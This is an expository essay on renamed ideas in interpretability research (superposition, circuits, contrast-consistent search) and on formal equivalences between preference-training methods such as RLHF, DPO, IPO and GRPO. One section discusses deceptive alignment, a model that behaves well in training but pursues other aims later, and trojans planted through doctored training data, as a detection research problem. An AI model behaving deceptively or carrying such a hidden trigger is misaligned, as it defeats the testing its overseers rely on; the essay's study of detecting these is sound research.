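In interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, the evidence that an idea has been renamed is usually a case report, in which someone who knows two literatures recognises an older idea in a newer paper. Critics of nature-themed optimisation could compare formulas, but the disputed idea in interpretability is often a concept or a research programme that has no formula.

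In a 2023 series of blog posts, Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, argued that interpretability researchers concerned with AI safety had reinvented, reframed or renamed several ideas from mainstream machine learning. Casper blamed this on the researchers' isolation. Most of them worked in a few places and knew one another, and Casper had often heard them advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading widely.

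Casper's pairings vary in strength. The safety community's work on superposition overlaps heavily with older work on entanglement. Circuit analysis and program synthesis address the same problem with different methods, and deceptive alignment overlaps only partly with trojans.

### Superposition and entanglement

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts, such as cats and cars. This makes networks harder to understand. Superposition is a property of a whole layer. Casper explained in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that a layer in superposition represents each concept as a combination of neurons, and that the directions of these combinations are not all at right angles, so activating one concept partly activates others.

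Other machine-learning researchers already used "entanglement" to mean that neurons and concepts don't match one to one. Casper dated this usage to a 2012 paper by Bengio and colleagues, and found "polysemous" and "superposition" in a 2016 paper by Arora and colleagues on words with several meanings. By 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues were using "polysemantic" and "superposition" for networks that recognise images.

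Superposition is best described as a special case of entanglement. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "cat" by raising both, and "car" by raising the first and lowering the second. The layer is entangled because each neuron responds to both concepts. But the two directions are at right angles, so the concepts do not interfere, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each concept its own axis. If the layer also has to represent "tree", some interference is unavoidable, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. This is superposition, and no rotation can remove the interference. Superposition has a precedent too, since Casper cites a 1989 paper by Thorpe on how networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

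Casper made a similar point about softmax linear units, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022 to reduce entanglement. These units make the neurons in a layer compete, so that a strongly active one suppresses the rest. This mechanism, called lateral inhibition, is much older, and the image classifier AlexNet used a form of it in 2012. However, the formulas differ. A softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a total for the whole layer, while AlexNet divided each activation by a quantity calculated from its neighbours. The two methods share a component, but that is not enough for any of the four grades of equivalence.

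Filan objected that one of the original papers on polysemanticity had discussed disentanglement. Casper agreed that the citations existed but thought the discussion could have been better. In the comments on the blog posts, one reader saw nothing necessarily wrong with two groups studying the same idea under different names, and joked that academics always complain that someone has failed to cite their favourite work. Casper, posting as scasper, replied that the real harm was confusion and redundant work. Casper said that the terminology had been confusing and that disentanglement researchers, unlike the safety community, had developed useful methods for building more interpretable networks.

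The reader then asked for a case in which one team claimed as new what an identifiable earlier paper already contained, arguing that researchers often work on the same topic but rarely do exactly the same technical thing. This standard is reasonable, and Casper's evidence on superposition meets it for the general concept but not for any particular algorithm.

Other readers defended reframing as valuable. Casper had some sympathy with this, and gave Filan the example of Turing machines and the lambda calculus, two equivalent definitions of computation that arguably taught researchers more together than either would have alone. But as Casper told one defender, some reframing being productive does not show that it was productive here. Settling this would require finding a result that researchers reached because they used one vocabulary rather than the other. Sparse autoencoders, which safety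 researchers took up largely to deal with superposition, may be such a result.

### Circuits, programs and a missing citation

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B" with the help of induction heads, components that find an earlier "A" and attend to whatever followed it.

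Casper divided circuit analysis into two steps, proposing a mechanism and then testing whether the network uses it. He argued that the first step is much like getting a computer to write programs, which computer scientists have long known to be hard. Starting from a description of the task resembles program synthesis, starting from examples of inputs and outputs resembles program induction, and starting from the network's weights resembles translating between programming languages. On this view, circuit analysis had succeeded mainly on toy problems because a person could guess the programs for them.

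Filan replied that interpretability researchers have all three kinds of information at once, and that they might also make progress with partial tools like type checkers, which catch some errors in a program without working out everything it does. Casper liked the idea but knew of few examples. A commenter asked why Casper had not mentioned reverse engineering compiled software, an analogy that circuit researchers had been using. Casper answered that these researchers had not gotten any methods from the analogy, while others could already extract decision trees and short programs from networks automatically.

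Another commenter found the connection plausible but thought "reinventing" and "renaming" were far too strong, and this seems right. Casper did not identify an earlier program-synthesis method that contains the working parts of circuit analysis, so the pair meets none of the four grades. The comparison is more useful as a prediction that analysing circuits by hand will not scale to complicated behaviour if proposing mechanisms is as hard as program synthesis.

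The testing step has a much closer precedent. Causal scrubbing, a 2022 method, resembles causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger, Icard, Potts and others had been applying to neural networks since 2020. Both can test a hypothesis about a network by swapping activations between runs, but they differ in whether the output should change if the hypothesis is correct. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it should hold an intermediate sum of 3 and output 6. A causal abstraction test might replace the activations that supposedly hold this sum with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6, where the sum is 9. The output should then change to 12. Causal scrubbing would take the replacement from a run that started with 3 and 0, whose sum is also 3, so the output should stay at 6.

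When a commenter suggested that causal scrubbing was another rediscovery, a member of the team behind it replied that they had known the earlier work well but thought their method was importantly different. They had forgotten to cite Geiger and colleagues in the post that introduced it. A missing citation is a fault, but it is poor evidence that a team didn't know the earlier work and rediscovered the idea independently.

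### Deceptive alignment and trojans

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, often by adding doctored examples to its training data. For instance, a classifier might label street signs correctly unless a sign has a yellow sticker on it. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well during training and testing but pursues other aims later. Casper originally described detecting and fixing the two as almost identical technical problems. Ordinary tests can miss both because they do not include the conditions that trigger the bad behaviour. Deception arises from a failure of training rather than from an attacker, but Casper thought this difference often mattered little in practice.

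Commenters saw larger differences. One pointed out that a deceptive model might gradually use its information about the world instead of waiting for a specific trigger. Casper strongly agreed and promised to add this to the post. Casper also accepted that knowing what deception looks like may be the most important part of the problem. Someone looking for a trojan in a classifier can search for inputs that produce a particular wrong label, but there is no comparable list of deceptive outputs to search for. Crudely planted trojans may also be detectable with shortcuts that would miss subtler faults. In the interview with Filan, Casper made the milder claim that trojans are "quite a bit like deceptive alignment".

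Trojaned models and deceptive models overlap, but a model can have a trojan without having aims of its own, and it can be deceptive without a fixed trigger. Trojans are still useful for testing detection tools, because researchers who plant one know what the tool should find. However, finding planted triggers does not show that a tool can find deception that has no trigger.

### Contrast-consistent search

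Casper's comments on one method led to a question that researchers could test. Language models sometimes give a false answer even when their activations contain information about the correct one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to recover that information without labelled examples.

CCS turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activation from every "No" statement, which largely removes the effect of the final word. It then trains a linear probe to give each statement a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

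(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly and calibrating their answers gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt contained wrong answers, the accuracy of direct answers from one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

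Casper thought "contrastive probing" would be a better name for CCS, because it trains a probe on contrasting pairs. Burns and colleagues do call it a probe, but their related-work section covers prompting and truthfulness and omits the probing literature, which already included probes trained without labels. Casper also preferred "self-supervised" to "unsupervised", since the method needs paired true and false statements. Casper called these points nitpicks, and they are weak evidence of relabeling because they place CCS in a known family of methods without identifying an earlier method with the same loss.

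The objection to the term "unsupervised" later gained some support for a different reason. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often, which requires knowing the labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a 2023 forum post, reports that unbalanced data can impair CCS and other methods that use contrast pairs.

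A more serious question was whether the new loss helped. Burns and colleagues had also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the direction in which data vary most. They subtracted the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations in each pair, applied PCA to the differences, and classified each question by which side of zero its difference fell on along the main direction. This was right 70.1% of the time, and a related clustering method scored 70.2%. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Emmons with pointing out that such alternatives are roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that much of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs.

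That percentage slightly overstates how well the alternatives did, because guessing would score 50%. Measured from that baseline, PCA achieved about 95% of the gain from CCS. The results also varied by model. PCA scored 3.6 points higher than CCS on RoBERTa, but 3.3 points lower on UnifiedQA and 12.3 points lower on T0, which Burns and colleagues left out of the average because it had been trained on most of the datasets.

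Emmons also found a precedent for the PCA version. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and applied PCA to find a direction for gender. This is nearly the same computation on different data, and a closer match than anything Casper had offered for CCS. Burns and colleagues cite the 2016 paper.

Algebra helps to explain why the results were so similar. Suppose a direction gives the two statements in a pair the scores *a* and *b*, which each average zero over the dataset. PCA looks for the direction that maximises

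average of (*a* − *b*)² = average of *a*² + average of *b*² − 2 × average of *ab*

The squares are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence, and the last term is large when the scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Emmons, who credits Nora Belrose with this decomposition, concluded that PCA implicitly captures both properties CCS was designed to find.

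Farquhar and colleagues then proved that the CCS loss cannot single out truth, because a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Such a probe would assign 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not, regardless of which answer is correct. The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so they tested this as well.

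In one experiment, either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to chance. PCA, another clustering method and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by the random word instead. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and all three methods tracked that opinion instead of the review.

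Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. This is weak evidence that they are similar, because two quite different methods will also agree more often than independent ones if the same questions are easy for both. CCS and PCA clearly differed in one experiment, in which Alice answered correctly except about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her errors, while PCA remained accurate.

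Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a larger difference. They ran CCS 30 times on each of nine datasets with Llama-2-7b, taking activations from the answer word or the full stop after it. At the answer word, PCA came within one point of the median CCS result on seven datasets. At the full stop, PCA fell almost to chance on three datasets where CCS still did well. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the five datasets on which CCS was most reliable.

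| Dataset | CCS, answer word | PCA, answer word | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop | New method, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 89 |
| Spanish–English translation | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Schouten and Bloem think PCA probably found a direction in which the activations varied a lot for other reasons, so that the squares in the formula above outweighed the product. Their new method drops the squares and keeps the product, and it recovers the lost accuracy without depending on a random starting point. Consistency therefore matters at the full stop, but it matters much less at the answer word. There, a probe trained on the confidence term alone scored between 81% and 100% on the same five datasets, while one trained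 only on the consistency term, which gives CCS its name, scored between 60% and 70%.

CCS is therefore not PCA under another name. The two methods meet the loosest grade of equivalence, which is producing the same measured results, only on some datasets and at some positions in the text. The CCS loss function was new, and it raised accuracy by about one percentage point in the original experiments. Neither method reliably finds truth. On a dataset about causes and effects, Schouten and Bloem found that the strongest direction tracked whether an event was pleasant.

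### What happened to the names

CCS kept its name, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still uses that name and builds on the method. CCS has also become a baseline for newer work. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a new method scores 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for CCS. CCS was tested at its best layer but with the settings from the original paper, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

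The field's own name is a jingle, a single name used for several things. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability": research into causal mechanisms inside a network, any research on a network's internals, the work of one community associated with AI safety, and interpretability research in general. Casper had complained of the opposite problem, in which one thing has several names.

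Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to the field's history. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced an image classifier. The approach was new in computer vision. But in 2021 the circuits researchers turned to language models, which another community had been studying with probes and single-neuron analyses since about 2016. Popular guides to the field often start their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers may never learn of the earlier work.

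Researchers who reinvent older methods may also repeat the mistakes of the earlier work. Early probing studies often lacked proper baselines, and many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that recent work inherits such weaknesses and repeats old debates about correlation and causation. Both have published in the older tradition, and they give examples, but no count, to support their statement that current research is "often reinventing" that tradition's methods.

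The two communities have since moved closer together. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report that an initial clash over "rediscovered" methods led to productive discussion, and that researchers now often classify probing as mechanistic, although probing is much older than the term. Vocabulary still makes it hard to search the literature, and therefore to check whether an idea is new. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka looked for work on mechanistic interpretability, narrow searches missed relevant papers that did not use the term, and broad ones returned papers from biology and engineering.

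The term "polysemantic" has also survived, and its history is now more fully documented. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites reports of polysemantic neurons in artificial networks from 2015 and in brains from 2007, as well as related theory by Hinton from 1981. Casper, Geiger and researchers from Anthropic helped write the paper. The terminology remains hard to follow, though. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 guide to interpretability terms, *The Story So Far*, began as a personal reference for remembering what everything is.

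### From single cases to a rate

A good case report shows that an idea has a precedent, which anyone can check by reading the older paper, but it can't measure how common renaming is. Casper, speaking to Filan, mentioned knowing "a couple of examples" of renamed work and chose a strong one to discuss. People rarely write posts about papers whose ideas turned out to be new, so there is no total to compare the known cases with.

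Estimating how often papers repeat earlier work would require choosing a sample without knowing which papers do so, and applying one standard of equivalence to all of them. The standard chosen would largely determine the result. Nearly every paper has a precedent if sharing a problem with an older field is enough, as in Casper's comparison of circuits with program synthesis, but none of the cases Casper raised would count if the update rules must be identical.

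## Mathematical equivalence between alignment methods

Methods for training language models on human preferences are expressed as formulas, unlike most of the ideas Casper compared, so researchers can try to prove that two of them are equivalent. The best-known proof, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), shows that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum with unlimited data, although they take different steps to reach it.

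### From RLHF to DPO

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, average reward minus β times the KL distance from the starting model, or reference policy. A policy is a model viewed as a set of probabilities for its possible responses. For one prompt, let π(*y*) be the probability that the trained model gives response *y*, π₀(*y*) the reference policy's probability, and *r*(*y*) the reward. In this notation, RLHF maximises the average, over the trained model's responses, of

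*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

To find the best policy, multiply each reference probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then divide by the total, *Z*, so that the results add up to 1:

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Solving this for *r* and putting the result into the objective turns the objective into

β log *Z* − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the optimum.

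Nobody can compute π\* directly for a language model, because *Z* is a sum over every possible response. RLHF approaches it by trial and error, with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead used the formula backwards, to express the reward in terms of the policy that is best for it:

*r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*

They then turned to the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption about how rewards produce preferences. It gives the probability that people prefer response *A* to response *B* as σ(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Only the difference between the rewards matters. Since β log *Z* is the same for both responses, it cancels, and the quantity nobody could compute disappears. With the trained model in place of π\*, the loss for a comparison between a preferred response *w* and a rejected response *l* is

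−log σ(β log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − β log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)))

This is the DPO loss. Minimising it is an ordinary classification problem that needs no new responses during training.

Suppose a prompt has only two responses, *A* and *B*. The reference policy gives each half the time, *A* earns 1 more unit of reward, and β is 0.5. The optimal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of *A* by e^(1/0.5) = 7.39, which gives about 88% *A* and 12% *B*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer *A* in σ(1) = 73.1% of comparisons. DPO uses only these comparisons. Its loss is lowest when the predicted preference rate matches the observed one, which happens when β times the log-odds of *A* equals 1. The log-odds are then 2 and the odds 7.39 to 1, so DPO also gives about 88% *A* and 12% *B*.

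### A similar loss with a different optimum

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) looks like a small change to DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derived it from an objective that replaces the reward with a win rate, the probability that people prefer a response to one drawn from the policy that supplied the data. The KL penalty stays, with τ in place of β. If *h* stands for log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)), the two losses for one comparison are:

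DPO: −log σ(β*h*)
IPO: (*h* − 1/(2τ))²

Both depend on the model only through *h*. But IPO pulls *h* towards a fixed target, while DPO always gains a little by making *h* larger. With τ = 0.5 the target is 1. In the two-response example, each comparison that *A* wins pulls the log-odds of *A* towards +1, and each one it loses pulls them towards −1. The best compromise is the average, 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462, which gives 61% *A* and 39% *B*. The two methods move further apart as people agree more:

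| Comparisons that *A* wins | DPO's final share of *A* (β = 0.5) | IPO's final share of *A* (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 73.1% | 88% | 61% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% | 73% |

DPO and IPO differ in more than how β and τ are scaled. In the second row, lowering τ to about 0.12 brings IPO to 88%, but this kind of adjustment can fail with three responses. Suppose their rewards are 5, 1 and 0, the reference policy treats them equally, and people compare every pair equally often. DPO makes the gap in log-probability between the first and second responses 4 times the gap between the second and third, while IPO makes it about 2.6 times. Changing τ multiplies both gaps by the same factor, so no value of τ reproduces the DPO policy.

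The name IPO is also ambiguous, because *IPO* (2025) presents an unrelated method that takes preferences from a language model's own likelihoods.

### What the proof assumes

The two-response example relied on four assumptions that favor the proof: unlimited data, comparisons that cover every response, a correct model of human preferences, and a network able to express the best policy. Each assumption can fail, with different consequences.

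With little data, preferences can be unanimous by chance. If people compare *A* and *B* only three times, *A* has a 39% chance of winning all three. DPO then pushes the probability of *A* towards 100% whatever the value of β, so the penalty for leaving the reference policy no longer limits the shift. RLHF has the same problem in theory, because a perfectly fitted reward model would make the reward gap infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is usually safer in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection. Stopping training early helps, but tuning β may not. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a problem in which DPO, even with the best β, converges exponentially more slowly than a variant with a stronger penalty.

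Missing comparisons leave the optimal policy undetermined. Suppose the example has a third response, *C*, which is never compared with anything, and the reference policy gives each response a third of the time. The DPO loss then fixes the odds of *A* against *B* at 7.39 to 1, but it does not depend on how often the model gives *C*. A policy that gives *C* 90% of the time has the same loss as one that gives it 10% of the time. IPO also controls only these ratios, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. RLHF samples from the model during training, so its KL penalty discourages a jump to 90%, but its reward model must still estimate the value of *C* without any comparisons that include it.

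Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy even when the Bradley–Terry preference model is false, as long as a best-fitting reward exists. For example, Bradley–Terry cannot represent a cycle in which people usually prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. If the three preferences are equally strong and people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, and both methods leave the reference policy unchanged, so neither represents what people prefer. When Bradley–Terry is false, the shared optimum also depends on which pairs people compared most often.

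The last assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose the policy has to use the same probabilities for two prompts, but the reward model can distinguish them. On one prompt, *A* is worth 4 more than *B*, and on the other it is worth 1 less. With β = 0.5, RLHF averages the reward differences, finds an advantage of 1.5 for *A*, and ends at 95% *A*. DPO averages the preference rates for *A*, 98.2% and 26.9%, and ends at 74% *A*. Both methods have perfect data and find the best available policy under their own objectives, but the results differ because neither method can reach the ideal policy.

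### Why online and offline training differ

DPO normally trains offline, on a fixed set of comparisons, while RLHF trains online, on responses the model writes as it learns. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that this difference should not matter if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. In the two-prompt example, if the reward model also had to treat both prompts alike, it would learn a reward gap of 0.51, and RLHF would end at 74%, like DPO. The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, so a shortage of data alone would not make the two methods' results differ.

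In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, however, online training consistently outperformed offline training. They trained Pythia language models to summarise text and used the DPO loss for both, so the result could not be due to a difference in optimiser. For the online version, they drew 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human comparisons, and used the best and worst as a new pair. They kept the hyperparameters and the number of training steps the same. With GPT-4o judging the summaries, the win rate for online training stayed 10 to 12 points higher as the amount of data changed.

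This is puzzling because a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. Swamy and colleagues examined several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of online training prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Online training also improved on an offline model even when all the comparisons came from a narrow range of responses, so varied data were not essential.

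They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judge (the reward model) from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then needs to consider only policies that are best for some simple judge. DPO has to learn the writer (the policy) directly. In theory, each can be derived from the other, but turning a reward into a policy requires a difficult search, while recovering the reward that a policy implies requires only a logarithm.

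Two further tests supported this. When the summaries were only two words long, which makes writing about as simple as judging, the online advantage shrank to around one percentage point. The advantage vanished when the reward was word overlap with a reference summary, because a judge who knows the reference could also write the answer. But a fixed data set can also cover two-word summaries much more easily, so better coverage could also explain the first result. All the experiments used summarisation and fairly small models. The gap is better established than its cause, since Swamy and colleagues cite several other teams that found one.

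### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference

The formula for π\* also has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence to give an updated belief, the posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior and e^(*r*/β) as the evidence. In the two-response example, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the evidence favours *A* by 7.39 to 1, and the posterior odds are 88 to 12. The RLHF objective and the negative KL distance to the posterior differ only by a constant and a scale factor, so they share the same optimum and also rank all other policies in the same order.

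If the goal is to sample from the posterior, one can filter the model's output instead of training the model. In the example, keeping every *A* and keeping each *B* with probability e^(−2), or 13.5%, would leave 88% *A* and 12% *B*, and would take about 1.8 attempts per answer. Fine-tuning uses most of its compute once, while filtering uses extra compute whenever someone uses the model. Although the two procedures share no steps, they are the same method at this level of description because they target the same posterior.

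Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that calling the method reinforcement learning merely redescribes it. They note that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They add that a related method, which minimises a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They need this second observation because a proof of equivalence alone cannot show which description is better. They also admit that the Bayesian view gives little help with choosing hyperparameters and does not explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL distance during training.

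The mathematics was already known when Korbak and colleagues applied it to language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and traces it to earlier work on control as inference, which Korbak and colleagues also credit. Safety researchers soon drew on the result in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) to discuss when a fine-tuned model might behave like the pretrained model updated on new information. The paper also cautions that explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping training early.

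A more recent Bayesian account links prompting and steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, suppose that a model holds a degree of belief in a concept, such as the persona it should adopt. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior. On a log-odds scale, the two effects should simply add up:

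log-odds of the behaviour = prior + effect of steering + evidence from examples

Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour start at −4 and the examples in a prompt add 3. The model then shows the behaviour 27% of the time. If steering adds another 2, the rate rises to 73%. Without the examples, the same steering would raise it only from 2% to 12%. Bigelow and colleagues fitted an additive model like this to Llama-3.1-8B's yes-or-no answers on five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. For steering strengths held out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average.

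This is good evidence that prompting and steering can substitute for each other on these questions. It does not establish any of the four grades of equivalence, since two interventions can have the same effect on one yes-or-no answer and different effects on everything else the model writes. The shared Bayesian vocabulary also does not connect steering to fine-tuning without further argument, because the prior is a distribution over texts for Korbak and colleagues and a belief about concepts for Bigelow and colleagues.

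### Proofs about gradients

A proof that two methods take the same training steps is stronger than a proof that they share an optimum. Swamy and colleagues give an example with a version of SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer human-written answers to its own. If the loss is linear, the update equals that of supervised fine-tuning plus a term that averages to zero, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Sampling the model's own answers therefore adds only noise and computing time. The proof needs no assumption about the network or the reward, but it does not cover the logistic loss that DPO uses.

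The claimed link between DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is looser. Developers often use GRPO for problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and scores each one 1 or 0. It subtracts the group's mean score, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the results as weights on the responses' gradients, the directions in which changing the network raises each response's probability fastest. If one response in four is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. The correct response gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one a weight of −0.58. Averaged over the group, and ignoring differences in length, the update is

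0.433 × (gradient of the correct response − average gradient of the wrong ones)

A DPO update is likewise a positive number times the gradient of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) concludes that GRPO is in effect online DPO. The formula is short and easy to rediscover, and it also appears in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026), *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026). The last gives the most exact statement, which is that the DPO and GRPO gradients differ only by positive weights when scores are 0 or 1 and updates are not clipped to limit their size.

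The weights matter a great deal, though. Wu and colleagues call a loss contrastive if its gradient is a weighted sum over preferred responses minus a weighted sum over rejected ones, with almost any weights allowed. IPO also fits this definition, but it ends at 61/39 where DPO ends at 88/12. DPO's weight shrinks as the model moves away from the reference policy in the preferred direction, while GRPO's depends on the share of correct answers in the group. Wu and colleagues also leave the KL penalty out of their analysis. Without it, the best GRPO policy gives correct answers 100% of the time, regardless of the starting policy. That may be fine for arithmetic, but when the reward represents human preferences, it is the collapse that Korbak and colleagues warned about.

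The comparison still led to a useful test. Wu and colleagues reasoned that if GRPO works by contrasting right and wrong answers, a group of two should be enough, although the usual explanation calls for large groups to estimate the average score accurately. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen, with one eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time.

This result also fits an older explanation, so it does not show that GRPO is DPO. Wu and colleagues prove that, averaged over many pairs, the weight on a response in a group of two equals its score minus the model's success rate. Subtracting such a baseline is standard in reinforcement learning. Small groups also provide no signal more often, which the average does not reflect. This happens when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, which has probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G* for a success rate *p*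 and group size *G*. When the model is right 90% of the time, 82% of pairs provide no signal, compared with 19% of groups of sixteen.

The titles of recent papers describe GRPO as secretly DPO, secretly a process reward model and secretly an off-policy algorithm. These descriptions can all be correct, because each holds under its own assumptions and concerns a different aspect of the method. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO implicitly scores the intermediate steps of an answer even though it receives a score only for the whole. This result is more valuable than a restatement of GRPO in other words, because they used it to find a flaw in how GRPO handles steps that occur with unequal frequency.

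### When a framework can absorb anything

In *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025) propose a single framework for the many published variants of DPO. The framework is inspired by mutual information, which here measures how much a model's answer depends on its prompt. They replace the reference policy in the DPO loss with a general prior, ζ, and recover eight methods, including DPO itself, by choosing a different ζ for each.

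Some of these derivations are informative. Tutunov and colleagues derive R-DPO, a DPO variant that discourages long answers, by setting ζ to the reference policy reweighted to favour short answers. R-DPO is therefore exactly DPO with a different reference policy, so its loss is not a wholly new kind of objective, and a developer could implement it by changing one input to existing DPO code.

Other derivations are less informative because of how Tutunov and colleagues choose the prior. They start from the loss they want to recover and work out which ζ produces it. Many variants compare a score *s* for the preferred response with the same score for the rejected one, and have a loss of the form −log σ(*s*(*w*) − *s*(*l*)). In the framework, the score of a response is α log(π(*y*)/ζ(*y*)), where α is a constant. Setting

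ζ(*y*) = π(*y*) e^(−*s*(*y*)/α)

makes this equal to *s*(*y*), whatever *s* may be. Let *s* be the number of times the letter "e" appears in a response. The framework then recovers "Letter-E Preference Optimisation", whose loss does not depend on the model at all and which therefore teaches it nothing. If a framework includes this method, membership says little about what the other members have in common.

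Tutunov and colleagues use the same freedom as the letter example. In five of their eight cases, ζ contains the probabilities of the model being trained, so it changes with every update. Their derivation of the best policy holds ζ fixed, so it doesn't apply to those cases. For SimPO and TIS-DPO, ζ also has to depend on whether people preferred the response. They choose ζ by hand to match each method, so the matching doesn't involve mutual information, which enters only when ζ is optimised.

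ORPO and CPO, two methods with additional constraints, do not fit the framework without extra conditions, which Tutunov and colleagues are reluctant to add without a principled reason. The recovered methods mostly share a logistic comparison between two scores. This shared form helps organise the literature, but it does not show that the scores are the same, and the paper contains no experiments.

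Deriving one method from another is stronger evidence of repetition when the derivation involves fewer free choices. Deriving R-DPO from DPO takes only one simple change to the reference policy, whereas a derivation that needs a new prior designed for each method is much weaker evidence. Another sign of a useful framework is that it leads to predictions. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built a general objective with a free function Ψ that turns preference probabilities into rewards. One choice of Ψ gives RLHF and DPO if Bradley–Terry holds, and another gives IPO. Because the first choice is unbounded, they predicted that DPO's KL penalty would have no effect when preferences were unanimous, and this happened in their small experiments.

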